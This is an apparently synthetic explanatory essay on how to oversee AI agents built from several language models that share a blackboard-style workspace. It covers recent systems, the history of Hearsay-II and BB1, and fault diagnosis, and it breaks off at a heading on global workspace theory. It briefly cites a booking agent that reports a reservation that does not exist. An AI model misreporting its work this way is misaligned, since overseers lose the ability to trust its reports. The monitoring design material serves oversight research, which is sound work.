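# Overseeing AI agents built from several models that share a workspace

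## What is a shared workspace, and what would it mean to oversee one?

A shared workspace is a record that several AI models can read and write, and through which they influence one another. It may be a database, a folder of files, a running document or a list of messages. Developers use one when they build an AI agent out of several language models. One model writes down what it has found, and another reads that later and builds on it. In many designs the two never communicate directly. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s in which specialist programs cooperated through a common database called the "blackboard".

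Overseeing such an agent means noticing when it goes wrong, finding out why, and stopping or correcting it. This is hard with one model and harder with several, because the agent's behavior can depend on which entries are in the workspace together and which model reads them next. Someone who watches each model separately can miss these interactions.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, passes the model its input, runs the tools the model calls for and carries out its actions. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. When an agent contains several models, each model is a component, along with its own instructions and tools. Research papers often call each component an "agent" and the whole a "multi-agent system". Anthropic's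 *Building multi-agent systems* uses that term for several model instances that have separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by code.

The trace is the stored log of what the components read, wrote and did during one run. It is different from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's testing guide, a booking agent can end by saying "Your flight has been booked" even if the database holds no reservation.

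### Direct messages and common records

Components can coordinate by sending each other messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports this in two ways. Subagents report back only to the conversation that started them, while members of an "agent team" message each other directly and, according to Anthropic's documentation, can also share a task list. If everything goes through a lead component, that component becomes a bottleneck. When one subagent discovers something relevant to another's work, it has to report it to the lead, which then has to pass it on. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), critical details often get lost or summarized away after several such handoffs.

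The alternative is a shared record with no central coordinator. Someone adds a question or a dataset to the store. Components check it for anything relevant, act on what they find and write their results back, until time runs out, new findings stop appearing or a designated component judges the answer sufficient. Computer scientists had a version of this by 1985 in Linda. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Linda's programs coordinated through a shared space without naming each other. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes a blackboard as gradually accumulating hypotheses, constraints and partial results that serve as the shared basis for later steps.

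Entries in a shared workspace are harder to oversee than direct messages because they have no specified receiver. Any component may read an entry at any later time, alongside any other entry. A log of who wrote what therefore doesn't show which components read an entry and could have been influenced by it. However, everything passes through one place, which makes the design convenient to study. *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies* presents Terrarium, a test bed that reuses the blackboard to examine misaligned components and attacks by outsiders.

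### One cycle of LbMAS

Han and Zhang (2025) built LbMAS, which they describe in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* as the first blackboard system made of language models. It is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It answers exam-style questions in general knowledge, science, date reasoning and mathematics, without using tools or acting in the outside world.

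Before the cycle starts, a model reads the question and proposes one to three experts who might help answer it. They join five standing roles: planner, decider, critic, conflict-resolver and cleaner. Each role is only a paragraph of instructions. For each component, the scaffold randomly picks one of two models, Llama-3.1-70b or Qwen-2.5-72b.

Then another language model, the control unit, acts as the scheduler. It receives the question, the current blackboard and a description of each component, and returns the names of the components that should act next. The scaffold runs the chosen components one after another. Each gets the entire blackboard in its prompt, and its output goes onto the blackboard before the next one runs.

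Say two experts have posted different answers. If the control unit picks the conflict-resolver, that component lists the contradicting messages and their writers. Those writers can argue it out in a private space that the others cannot read, and afterwards each posts a new message in public. The critic, when its turn comes, lists messages that look wrong and gives its reasons. The cleaner copies out messages it finds useless or redundant, and the system removes them. The decider either gives a final answer, which ends the run, or replies that it is waiting for more information. Han and Zhang capped the cycle at four rounds. They also tried settling the answer by vote: every component gives an answer, and the system takes the one with the highest total similarity to the others,

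V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i.

The two methods scored almost the same.

Components in LbMAS keep no private memory. Han and Zhang removed the usual memory module because the blackboard already holds the history. This makes oversight easier, since a copy of the blackboard from when a component ran, together with the component's instructions and any private debate it took part in, contains nearly all the information it had to work with.

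The cleaner makes oversight harder because once it has removed an entry, the final blackboard no longer shows what earlier components read. An entry can shape the plan in round one and be gone by round two, and only a separate trace would preserve it. Han and Zhang tried a gentler version, in which the cleaner marks redundant messages but leaves them in place. Accuracy fell from 85.17% to 84.38% on MMLU (general knowledge), from 54.04% to 53.53% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and from 72.60% to 71.00% on MATH. Those tests have 1,140, 198 and 500 questions, so the drops amount to nine, one and eight questions. Han and Zhang read this as proof that the blackboard needs managing, but it looks like a small loss in exchange for keeping the evidence, and part of it may be noise, since the models' answers vary from run to run.

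LbMAS had a modest lead across six benchmarks, averaging 81.68%, against 80.56% for Chateval, a system in which models debate, and 80.09% for a single Qwen model that reasons step by step. The biggest gain was on GPQA, where LbMAS scored 54.04% and the single Qwen 44.94%. On MATH, the single Qwen did better, scoring 76.4% to LbMAS's 72.8%. The weaker Llama model in the pool seems to have lowered the MATH score, since an all-Qwen LbMAS scored 78.6% and an all-Llama one did worse than Llama alone.

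Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let each component decide whether to respond. Accuracy barely changed, but token use (the amount of text the models process) rose to about 3 to 4.5 times the original. On these tasks, the control unit mostly saves money. It is also useful for oversight because it makes the order of work explicit in a single place.

### Google's system, where helpers volunteer

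*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes a Google system that uses the blackboard differently. The system has to answer a question from a "data lake", a large collection of files in mixed formats, only a few of which contain the answer. One main component works on the question. Several subordinate components each handle one cluster of files, and another searches the web.

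The main component posts a request on the blackboard rather than assigning work. The request describes, for instance, the likely column names and data formats, and each helper answers only if it has something to contribute. In one documented run, three of eight helpers responded with file locations, code for loading the data and notes on its structure, and together they covered every file the question needed. Replies go to a separate board that only the main component reads, so helpers never see one another's contributions. The channel between helpers is therefore much narrower than in LbMAS, and one helper's error can reach another only if the main component repeats it in a later request.

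The tests used three data-science benchmarks and compared the blackboard with three other arrangements: putting all available files into the prompt, retrieving the five files that best match the question, and a "master-slave" version in which the same main component calls helpers by name. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | All files in prompt | Retrieval | Helpers called by name | Blackboard |
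|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.21% | 3.87% | 5.03% | 7.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.32% | 14.52% | 14.49% | 16.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.71% | 18.51% | 24.01% | 28.53% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.11% | 23.00% | 27.63% | 31.43% |

The most informative comparison is between letting helpers volunteer and calling them by name, because little differs except how the work is allocated. Volunteering did better with all four models, at about 1.8 times the cost per question and with similar running time. It also found the right files more often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its F1 score, which combines the share of needed files found with the share of found files that were needed, was 0.561, against 0.513 for calling helpers by name. On the legal and wildfire questions, though, calling helpers by name was better at finding files.

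Even the blackboard version found only 53% of the needed files on average. It presumably missed some of the others because the helpers that held them didn't respond. Such failures are hard to oversee because a helper that wrongly declines to answer leaves no entry to inspect.

### Records that only grow

Most newer systems don't let components erase shared entries. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, which runs on top of coding agents such as Claude Code and has no control unit. Components claim jobs from a task queue and post findings to an append-only log, where entries can be added but never changed. A component that finds a defect in a shared result posts a "FAIL" entry to report when the defect occurs, and the fix is posted as another new entry. On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal,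 DeLM with two components running GPT-6 Astra scored 85.00%, against 71.67% for OpenAI's Codex agent with the same model. With Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM scored 93.33% and Claude Code scored 81.67%.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the shared log with direct messages and kept everything else fixed. With GPT-6 Astra, accuracy dropped by 3 points, which means little given only ten tasks and a 13-point spread between runs. The effect on speed was clearer, with the full system running 1.54 times as fast as a single agent and the direct-message version only 1.09 times as fast. Their explanation is that messages do not form a record that components can revisit and correct.

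Mistakes also spread through the log. Accuracy on the same tasks fell by 3 to 4 points when the number of components went from two to four. Mao and colleagues point out that with more components, each one assembles more of its solution from its peers' parts, so one defective part can damage several solutions.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare measurement of how much components rely on work they have not checked. In its system, ScaleMAS, every entry lists the earlier entries or sources it builds on, and nobody can edit or delete it afterwards. This lets the researchers trace a final answer back through its references. They tested the system on a web-research benchmark without assigning any division of labor. With two components, 9% of correct answers relied on a peer's entry about a key document that the answering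 component had never opened. With eight components, the share was 24%.

This reliance is useful. When Qi and colleagues let each of four components read only its own entries, accuracy on that benchmark fell from 55.1% to 46.8%. But a false entry would spread in the same way, and the 24% counts only correct answers.

### A contract with the wrong end date

Suppose a company has an agent that manages its supplier contracts. One contract ends in May, and the company wants to cancel it with a month's notice. The agent has four components that share a workspace. The searcher looks up the contract and posts that it ends in March, perhaps because it opened an outdated version. The planner reads this entry and posts a plan to send the cancellation notice in February, giving March as the end date. The checker sees only the plan. It confirms that the notice would go to the right supplier a month before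 the stated end date, and approves the plan. The sender reads the approved plan and emails the notice in February, two months too early.

Three of the four components worked properly given the text they had. The fourth made a small factual error and did not handle the email. Someone who reviewed only the checker would see it sensibly approve a consistent plan.

The contract case is at best a mild example of emergent behavior. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviors as those that a complex entity made of interacting parts exhibits but none of the parts exhibits when viewed individually. For example, it might be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behavior well. The paper also distinguishes emergence from accumulation, where many small effects add up. In the contract case,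 checking the searcher against the real contract would expose the false date, but no review of a single component would reveal that the team's approval step never covers the date.

A purer case is the "reactive loop" in Anthropic's account of coordination patterns. One component posts a finding, another posts a follow-up, the first responds to that, and the system keeps spending money without making progress, though each reply may be reasonable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says structures of this kind, in which the parts produce the system's behavior and are then changed by it, are of special interest for interacting agents. A shared workspace has this loop built in, because its components write to it and then read what has been written.

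### Noticing, attributing and intervening

Oversight of the contract agent involves three separate jobs, and success at one does not bring the others.

Noticing means detecting that something is wrong, preferably before February. Checking only the final results is a poor way to do this. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scores can hide dangerous actions an agent took along the way, and that evaluators need to analyze the logs. Here even the log could mislead, because it ends with an approved plan and a sent email, just as the log of a successful run would.

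Attributing means identifying which component, entry or setting caused the outcome. If the supplier calls to ask about the strange notice, the company knows there is a problem but not where it came from. The sender did not introduce the error, though it is the obvious suspect. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, future records should show which component introduced a claim, which one verified or reused it, which message carried it and which step caused the failure. People may also disagree about the cause. The searcher posted the false date, but whoever configured the checker to see only the plan removed the best chance of catching it.

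Intervening means changing what happens, for example by blocking the email, correcting the entry or stopping the run. It can succeed without attribution, up to a point. A person who blocks the notice in February prevents the harm, but the March date stays in the workspace, where the next planner can read it. Correcting the date without changing the plan isn't enough either, because the planner has already read the old entry and nothing makes it reread the entry. DeLM deals with this by instructing components to reread the log and resolve any relevant open failure before they submit. Its traces suggest that components do pick up changes. In 80.3% of component runs, a component that had copied a shared file later copied a revised version of it.

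### Six attachment points

An attachment point is a place in the system where a developer can put a record, a check or a monitor. A monitor is a program, model or person that watches the run and can stop it or raise an alarm. A system with a shared workspace has six main attachment points.

1. A component's reasoning: the working text that a model produces before it writes an entry or acts. If the searcher came across two versions of the contract and picked one, this may be the only place where the choice shows.
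2. Its writes: the moment when a component submits an entry and the workspace has not yet accepted it. ScaleMAS has a check here, and turns away any entry that cites something nonexistent.
3. The stored entries: the workspace as it stands, with all its entries side by side. LbMAS's critic, conflict-resolver and cleaner all work at this point. If another entry gave the May date, a comparison would bring out the contradiction.
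4. The scheduler: the choice of who acts next. A rule at this point could keep the sender from running until some component has compared the date with the contract itself.
5. The reads: what the scaffold hands to each component. The contract agent has its worst design fault here, since the checker receives the plan without the entry or the document behind it.
6. The outside actions: emails, payments, deleted files, anything that leaves the system. This is the last stop before the notice reaches the supplier.

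Not every system has all six. LbMAS only answers questions, so it has no outside actions to guard. DeLM has no scheduler, although its task queue does part of that job by letting only one component claim each item. Google's system spreads the scheduling across its helpers. Each helper decides whether to respond, so a rule about who must act would have to go into every one of them.

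## How did early blackboard systems decide what to do next and diagnose their own faults?

In the speech-understanding system Hearsay-II, a single scheduling program gave every waiting action a numerical rating and ran the one rated highest. The system evolved between 1971 and 1976, according to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, and many later systems had a similar organization. Users asked it spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?", using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reported in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) that it interpreted about 90% of test sentences correctly.

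Speech makes scheduling hard because each uncertain guess leads to more. If a listener can't distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", there are four possible phrases around the name "Bob", and each suggests different neighboring words. Running every program that had something to add would have overloaded the computer, so Hearsay-II had to choose its next action before it was clear which guesses were right.

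### Hypotheses, knowledge sources and the queue

The entries on Hearsay-II's blackboard were hypotheses about what the speaker had said. Each belonged to a level, such as segment (a short stretch of sound), syllable, word, word sequence or phrase. It had a label, a start and end time within the recording, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Links joined it to the hypotheses it was derived from, so a programmer could trace a phrase back to its words, syllables and sounds. Two hypotheses competed if they were incompatible readings of the same stretch of sound.

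Each knowledge source was a program with a condition, which specified the situations in which it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution. For example, POM turned segments into syllable hypotheses. MOW's condition was the appearance of a new syllable hypothesis, and its action was to propose words containing that syllable. When POM wrote a syllable hypothesis to the blackboard, the change made MOW eligible to run without POM calling it.

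Eligible actions waited in a priority queue, each with two descriptions attached. The stimulus frame was the set of hypotheses that had satisfied the condition, and the response frame was a standardized description of the changes the action would probably make. For MOW, the stimulus frame would contain a particular syllable, and the response frame would describe the new word hypotheses expected in a time interval around it. The scheduler could therefore estimate an action's value without running it or having built-in knowledge of the program behind it.

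On every cycle, the scheduler recalculated the priorities, took the top item off the queue and ran it. Any resulting change to the blackboard triggered the conditions of other knowledge sources, which could add new actions to the queue. The priorities also depended on how credible and how long the best hypotheses were at each level and in each stretch of time, and on how much work the system had done since creating them. If a promising hypothesis did not soon become part of a larger one, the system could lower its confidence in it.

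All of this depended on the ratings, which came from a program called RPOL. It ran at high priority immediately after any action that created or changed a hypothesis, and calculated the hypothesis's rating from information that other knowledge sources had attached to it. The scheduler's ratings were therefore always current, but not necessarily good. Erman and colleagues call Hearsay-II's method of combining ratings ad hoc. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), a rival system from Bolt Beranek and Newman, calibrated each knowledge source's ratings against its record on test data and combined them using Bayes' theorem.

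A few "policy" knowledge sources adjusted the search without making guesses about speech. One of them, WORD-CTL, set how many words MOW should propose in each stretch of the recording, and raised the number if the search stalled. A trivial change to WORD-CTL, limiting MOW to proposing words at the beginning of the recording, made the higher levels of the system work from left to right without changes to the other programs.

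### One question, from sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues follow a 2.25-second spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through 39 processing steps. The first few steps turned the recording into segments, syllables and words in a fixed order. These steps produced 90 word hypotheses, of which four were correct: ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN. ANY and FEIGENBAUM were missing.

Another program then joined neighboring words into four starting points, called islands. The two correct islands were ARE at the beginning (rated 97) and AND FELDMAN at the end (90). The other two were EIGHT (85) and SHAW AND MARVIN (75).

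When Hearsay-II extended ARE to the right, the grammar allowed 292 next words, and comparison with the sound eliminated 277. Among the remaining 15, the wrong word REDDY scored 85 and the correct word ANY only 65. The phrase "Are Reddy" was therefore rated 91, ahead of "Are any" at 86. A scheduler that always extended the best-rated phrase would have continued from the wrong one. Hearsay-II's scheduler instead turned to other islands that were almost as good.

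Working backward from AND FELDMAN, the system found FEIGENBAUM. The word's rating of 80 was lower than REDDY's, but it was much longer, and length counted towards priority. The system tried several words in front of FEIGENBAUM, and BY was the best. When it added ANY in front of BY, it recognized the same ANY as the last word of "Are any" and merged the two pieces into a complete sentence rated 85.

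The system kept searching for about ten more steps because the first complete sentence was not guaranteed to be the best. It dropped several dozen weak competitors, explored openings such as "Are Reddy cited by", and accepted the first sentence when none of these openings led to a better one.

Some queued actions never ran. One would have run a program to extend the phrase SHAW AND MARVIN, but it stayed in the queue because better candidates kept coming first. Such a queue is useful for oversight because it contains the options the system passed over as well as the one it chose, while a log of completed actions would show only the chosen ones.

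Even so, some information stayed off the blackboard. MOW stored some candidate words privately in case the system needed them later, and most knowledge sources kept intermediate results in private data structures. When the developers tried to move that internal work onto the blackboard, they either failed completely or slowed the system down intolerably.

### Scheduling is only as good as the ratings

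Two experiments tested whether choosing the most promising action, which Erman and colleagues call opportunistic scheduling, improved performance. One compared it with an unordered version that ran all the conditions, then all the actions they had created, and repeated the cycle. The opportunistic version failed to recognize 29% of utterances word for word, compared with 48% for the unordered version, and took less than half the processing time.

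In the other experiment, one version of the system started from islands anywhere in the utterance, and the other started from single words at the beginning and worked from left to right. The error rate was 33% for the island version and 53% for the left-to-right version. On utterances that both recognized correctly, the island version took 70% as much time. The 29% and the 33% are not comparable because the vocabularies, grammars and test sentences varied between experiments.

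The island result did not hold in experiments with HWIM and a system from the Stanford Research Institute, where starting from islands was worse than some kinds of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other teams' use of single words as starting points, whose ratings were much less reliable than those of the multi-word islands Hearsay-II used. When Hearsay-II started from single-word islands, it did worse too. The freedom to start anywhere seems to have helped only when the system had good evidence about where to start.

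Earlier versions of Hearsay-II had shown the same thing at the lower levels. They also scheduled work on segments, syllables and words opportunistically, passing any interesting hypothesis up or down at once, which proved "ineffective and harmful". MOW's initial proposals included only about 75% of the words the speaker had actually said. When the correct word was included, its average rank was about 4.5, among some 20 wrong words. Pursuing the highest-rated word would often have meant pursuing an error, which would then have filled the queue with more work.

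The developers responded by fixing the order of processing at those levels, so that in the final version each low level finished before the next one began. Opportunistic scheduling started only at the level of word sequences, where the grammar and the fit between neighboring words made the ratings more reliable.

A team can measure this kind of reliability before it lets ratings guide a system, by running test cases with known answers and checking how high the correct hypothesis ranks among its competitors. Measuring only the accuracy of the final answer is not enough, because later stages may be using a lot of extra computation to correct bad rankings, or may soon fail to correct them.

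### HARPY did better without a blackboard

HARPY, also from Carnegie Mellon, was built for the same task and did almost none of this. Before anyone spoke to it, a compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how sounds change between words into one network. The network for the 1,011-word vocabulary had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Every path through the network was a sentence the grammar allowed, represented as a sequence of sounds.

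At run time, a fairly simple program moved through the recording from left to right, scoring paths by how well they matched the sound so far. It dropped any path whose score fell too far below the best one, so more paths survived when the sound was ambiguous than when one path was clearly ahead. The program had no blackboard and didn't have to choose which specialist should act next.

HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences and Hearsay-II 9%. HARPY also used about a third of the computation, 28 million instructions per second of speech compared with 85 million. Erman and colleagues consider the two sets of results directly comparable. But Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences, so 9% means two mistakes, and the difference in accuracy could easily be luck, though the difference in computation is harder to dismiss.

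They suggest three reasons for HARPY's accuracy. It was efficient enough to keep poor-looking paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the correct one early. It had better rules for the sounds between words, which Hearsay-II could have adopted. It had also received much more debugging and tuning, partly because tests took few resources and its structure had settled earlier. Only the first reason is about control, and it counts against selective scheduling because a system that must choose early can choose wrongly.

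Erman and colleagues conclude that HARPY's design is excellent for simple, tightly constrained languages, but they expect trouble in adding more complex kinds of knowledge to its network. They also think that once someone finds a satisfactory method for a problem, it makes sense to compile that method and give up the flexibility. This is good advice for agents too, because if developers already know the order in which components should work, a fixed script leaves fewer decisions to oversee.

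HWIM's designers kept a scheduler but gave it detailed knowledge of the programs it controlled. For one scheduling method, they could prove that the first complete sentence HWIM found would have the highest rating of any it could construct. The proof assumed that one component, the word matcher, would never rate a predicted word higher than the best word it had found in that place at the start. Even if that assumption held, the highest-rated sentence could still be wrong. HWIM misunderstood 56% of its test sentences, but comparing it with the other two systems would be unfair because its task allowed many more possible words at each point.

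### BB1 and the control problem

Barbara Hayes-Roth, a researcher at Stanford, called the scheduler's general task the "control problem", which is deciding which possible action a system should perform at each point in solving a problem. Hearsay-II chose its actions with a formula whose settings the developers had tuned by watching training runs. A programmer could look up why one action had outranked another, but the formula did not state the plan behind it.

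Hayes-Roth treated control, the choice of what to do next, as another problem to solve on a blackboard. Hearsay-III, a successor to Hearsay-II, had already used a second blackboard for scheduling decisions. Hayes-Roth's system, BB1, has a domain blackboard for the problem and a control blackboard for the plan. Control knowledge sources write the plan and revise it as the system runs.

*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes a basic cycle of three steps. BB1 carries out the scheduled action, which changes one of the blackboards. It then updates the agenda of pending actions and rates all of them against the current control plan. Finally, it schedules the action with the highest rating. Control actions, which change the rules for choosing actions, are on the same agenda as ordinary ones, so the system can interrupt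 its work on the problem to carry them out.

One example is PROTEAN, a program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from chemical constraints. Its control blackboard contains broad strategies, such as assembling one partial arrangement of the protein's pieces. Below these are narrower "focus" decisions that favor certain kinds of action, such as fixing long, rigid pieces relative to a reference piece. An action gets a higher rating if it fits the active focuses.

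At cycle 27, PROTEAN's highest-priority action was to position two helices (coiled sections of the protein) relative to each other. That action could not run yet because one of them, helix 3, had no fixed position relative to the reference piece, so PROTEAN ran a lower-priority action. This left helix 2 with too many possible locations, which triggered a control knowledge source to post a focus favoring actions that would narrow them down. The blocked action triggered another control knowledge source, which posted a focus on fixing helix 3's position.

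At cycle 30, the scheduler used all the active focuses and chose to fix helix 3. This unblocked the original action, and the system switched off the focus that had served its purpose. It then narrowed down the locations of helix 2 and switched off the focus for that step as well. At cycle 34, it returned to the action it had been unable to perform at cycle 27.

The control blackboard lets a reader see that the action in cycle 30 served a temporary goal, find the blocked action that led to that goal, and check when the goal ended. Without it, the action would look like an isolated choice. Johnson and Hayes-Roth write that BB1's ability to explain its own actions depends critically on this architecture. They refer to other reports for demonstrations, so their paper shows only the raw material for an explanation.

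The plan is a trustworthy record in one respect, since the scheduler calculates its ratings from it and it isn't written after the fact. But it shows only how a choice followed from the plan. A system with a bad plan or bad data will produce a clear record of doing the wrong thing, and someone will still have to find out why.

### A broken sensor and a track that stopped growing

Hudlická and Lesser (1984), in *Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, designed a system to diagnose faults in a blackboard system called the Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, whose architecture was based on Hearsay-II. The testbed interpreted sounds from moving vehicles to map which vehicles had passed and what paths they had taken. It built hypotheses about signal locations, then group locations, then vehicle locations, and finally vehicle tracks. Each new hypothesis led the testbed to create goals,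 which described higher-level hypotheses it might be able to build next.

Like many such systems, the testbed had settings for how much to trust each source of data. Developers chose these for typical tasks, often ad hoc, and the system rarely changed them during a run. Hudlická and Lesser wanted it to detect when the settings no longer suited the task. In their design, a detection module would check for warning signs, such as important goals that stayed unmet, contradictory results, or a queue with nothing promising in it. A diagnosis module would then find the cause, and a replanning module would change the settings.

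The diagnosis module had a written model of how the testbed should behave. In simplified form, the model was a chain of states: a low-level hypothesis exists, the system creates a goal in response, it schedules an action to meet the goal, the action runs, and a higher-level hypothesis appears. The module could check each state against the testbed's records. The model had layers, so one transition between states in the coarse version expanded into several states in a more detailed one.

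In one example, a vehicle passes eight locations from left to right, and sensor A detects it at all eight. Sensor B overlaps with sensor A, and the settings give B's data more weight because B is supposed to be more reliable. As a result, A's signals from locations 5 to 8 get low ratings. But B is broken, so it misses the vehicle and generates short bursts of noise, which get very high ratings.

The testbed uses A's strong early data to build a correct track through locations 1 to 4. The action that would extend the track to location 5 relies on A's low-rated data, so it gets a low priority, while the noise produces many high-priority actions. The scheduler, working as designed, runs these first, so the system spends all its time joining bits of noise into short segments and never extends the correct track.

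The warning sign is that an important goal, extending the track to location 5, has long gone unmet. The diagnosis module starts from that goal and works back through the model to check which states the testbed reached, a method called backward causal tracing.

| State, in the order checked | Reached in this run? |
|---|---|
| The goal of extending the track is satisfied | No |
| A track through locations 1 to 5 exists | No |
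| A track through locations 1 to 4 exists | Yes |
| The system scheduled an action to extend that track | Yes |
| The action ran | No |
| The action had the highest rating in the queue | No |

The first three checks use the coarse model and locate the fault between the short track and the longer one. The module then switches to the detailed layer to examine that gap. The action was queued but never ran because other actions always outranked it.

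Whether an action is "highest in the queue" depends on the other actions' ratings, so the module needs another method, comparative reasoning. It compares how the blocked action and the action that reached the top of the queue got their ratings. An action's rating depends on the rating of its data, which depends on vehicle locations. These depend on group locations, which depend on signal locations. At each level, the blocked action's data has the lower rating. At the lowest level are the sensor values, which depend on each sensor's weight and the strength of the actual signal.

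The module follows only the comparisons in which the blocked action comes out lower. One of these leads to sensor A's weight, which is lower than sensor B's. The model contains no earlier cause for that setting, so the module reports the setting as a fault.

The strength of the signal is still unknown because the testbed has no record of the sounds. The module tries to infer it from what the two sensors registered, but no single value fits, since sensor A's data imply a weak signal and sensor B's imply none. To resolve this, the module compares both sensors with a model of an ideal one, whose data should fit together over time. All of A's data fit into a single track, while B's never connect across more than two locations. The module concludes that B is broken. Its complete diagnosis also includes too low a weight for sensor A.

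The finding about A's weight is less solid than the finding that B was broken. Giving A less weight might have been sensible if B had been working, and it became a fault because B was broken. Comparing the ratings explained why the noise had outranked the vehicle, but it could not show that this ranking was wrong. The comparison even used an action that processed noise as its example of success. The model of an ideal sensor was needed to show the error.

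The example also shows that finding the cause is different from fixing the problem. Disconnecting B would probably have let the track grow, since the low-priority action would eventually have reached the top of the queue. An operator who found only the weight setting might also have restored the track by raising A's weight far enough, but the broken sensor B would have stayed in service and kept producing noise.

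### What Hudlická and Lesser had running

By 1984, Hudlická and Lesser had implemented the basic model and the mechanism that carried known values from one state to another. They were still adding comparative reasoning, so the middle of the example describes something they had designed but not finished building. They hoped that a deeper model, which would include the reasons for the expected behavior, could later give the replanning module the knowledge it needed.

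Hudlická and Lesser (1987), in *Modeling and Diagnosing Problem-Solving System Behavior*, report that the diagnosis module identified faults in a distributed version of the testbed, including bad settings and broken hardware. They also developed techniques for handling the large amounts of data in the system's intermediate results.

The 1987 paper uses comparative reasoning more generally, for cases where there is no absolute standard for correct behavior. For instance, no rule fixes what rating an action should have. The diagnosis module then chooses its own standard: it finds something in the same system that did reach the desired state and compares it with what failed to.

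### What carries over to language models

Backward tracing carries over well, at least for the scaffold, because a developer can write down what the scaffold should do. Suppose the developer of the contract agent had specified that some component must compare the end date with the contract before the sender runs. After the early notice went out, a diagnosis program could check the steps in turn and find that the scaffold ran the checker but the checker's input did not include the contract. The program would find this configuration fault without using any information about how language models work.

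The developer would have to think of that requirement in advance, because the diagnosis can't cover anything left out of the model of correct behavior.

Tracing also stops at the edge of each component. In the testbed, a rating came from other ratings by a known calculation, so the module could trace it back to a sensor's weight. If the contract agent's searcher had both versions of the contract in its input and chose the older one, the trace would show the input and the output but no comparable calculation between them. HWIM's kind of guarantee fails for the same reason, since it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a language model will never rate a later candidate above its first choice.

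The queue needs little adaptation. A scaffold can record the exact text each component received as its stimulus frame. It can also store the actions that were waiting and never ran, which would reveal a neglected check of the contract just as it revealed the neglected track. A response frame is harder to produce because a language model's output is less predictable, though the scaffold can require each component to declare what kinds of entry it may write.

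BB1's control blackboard can be applied to systems built from several models if ordinary code chooses the next step using posted rules. It is less convincing if the scheduler is itself a language model, like LbMAS's control unit. Developers could have the model post a reason with every choice, which would look much like BB1's plan. But BB1 used its focuses to calculate the ratings, whereas a language model's stated reason may have had little to do with its choice.

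Developers should treat ratings from language models as cautiously as MOW's. It is easy to have a component attach a confidence score to each entry and a scheduler sort by it. Before relying on the scores, developers should check how highly correct entries rank against competing wrong ones, separately for each kind of entry. If the ranking is poor, they can do as Hearsay-II did and finish collecting the evidence at that stage before anything chooses between the candidates.

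Comparative reasoning is attractive because nobody has to write down what a correct answer looks like. An investigator can compare a failed run with a successful one, or an entry that other components ignored with one they used. But language models vary from run to run, so two runs will differ in many ways unrelated to the failure. The testbed's module could trace a single difference down through the levels because it had formulas for how each number depended on the one below. Investigators today have no such formulas for what happens inside the components. The choice of comparison also matters, because a run can succeed by luck, just as noise can reach the top of a queue.

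The test that exposed sensor B carries over least well to language models. Random noise doesn't form a consistent track, so consistency was a good sign that sensor A was working, but language models' errors are often consistent. In the contract case, the searcher's entry, the plan and the approval all have the same wrong date, in March. A program looking for inconsistent entries would find nothing wrong. If another component then posted the correct date, which is in May, the program would flag that entry as the faulty one.

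## What do global workspace models add about access and broadcast?

For one short spoken question, Hearsay-II put 90 word hypotheses on its blackboard, and each specialist program worked on the ones that concerned it. Global workspace theory describes a much smaller shared record. Many specialists work in parallel, their results compete for its few places, and the winning content goes to all the specialists at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed the theory in the 1980s to explain consciousness, but it is also a proposal for organizing any system with many parts.

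*In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) compares the mind to a theater. The stage is working memory, which holds about seven items, or about four if the person can't rehearse them. Possible thoughts, images and sensations compete to get onto the stage, and attention works like a spotlight that picks out the most significant. Whatever is in the spotlight goes out to the audience, a vast number of specialized processes outside consciousness. The message is "'broadcast' globally, but it is interpreted locally", so each process makes its own use of it. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, the question is on stage, some process in the audience finds the answer, and the answer then appears on stage.

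*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes the workspace in engineering terms, as a common space of fixed capacity, with attention as the policy for admitting relevant information and keeping the rest out. Global workspace theory is contested in neuroscience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested it against integrated information theory in 256 participants, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully upheld.

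### Broadcasting and consulting

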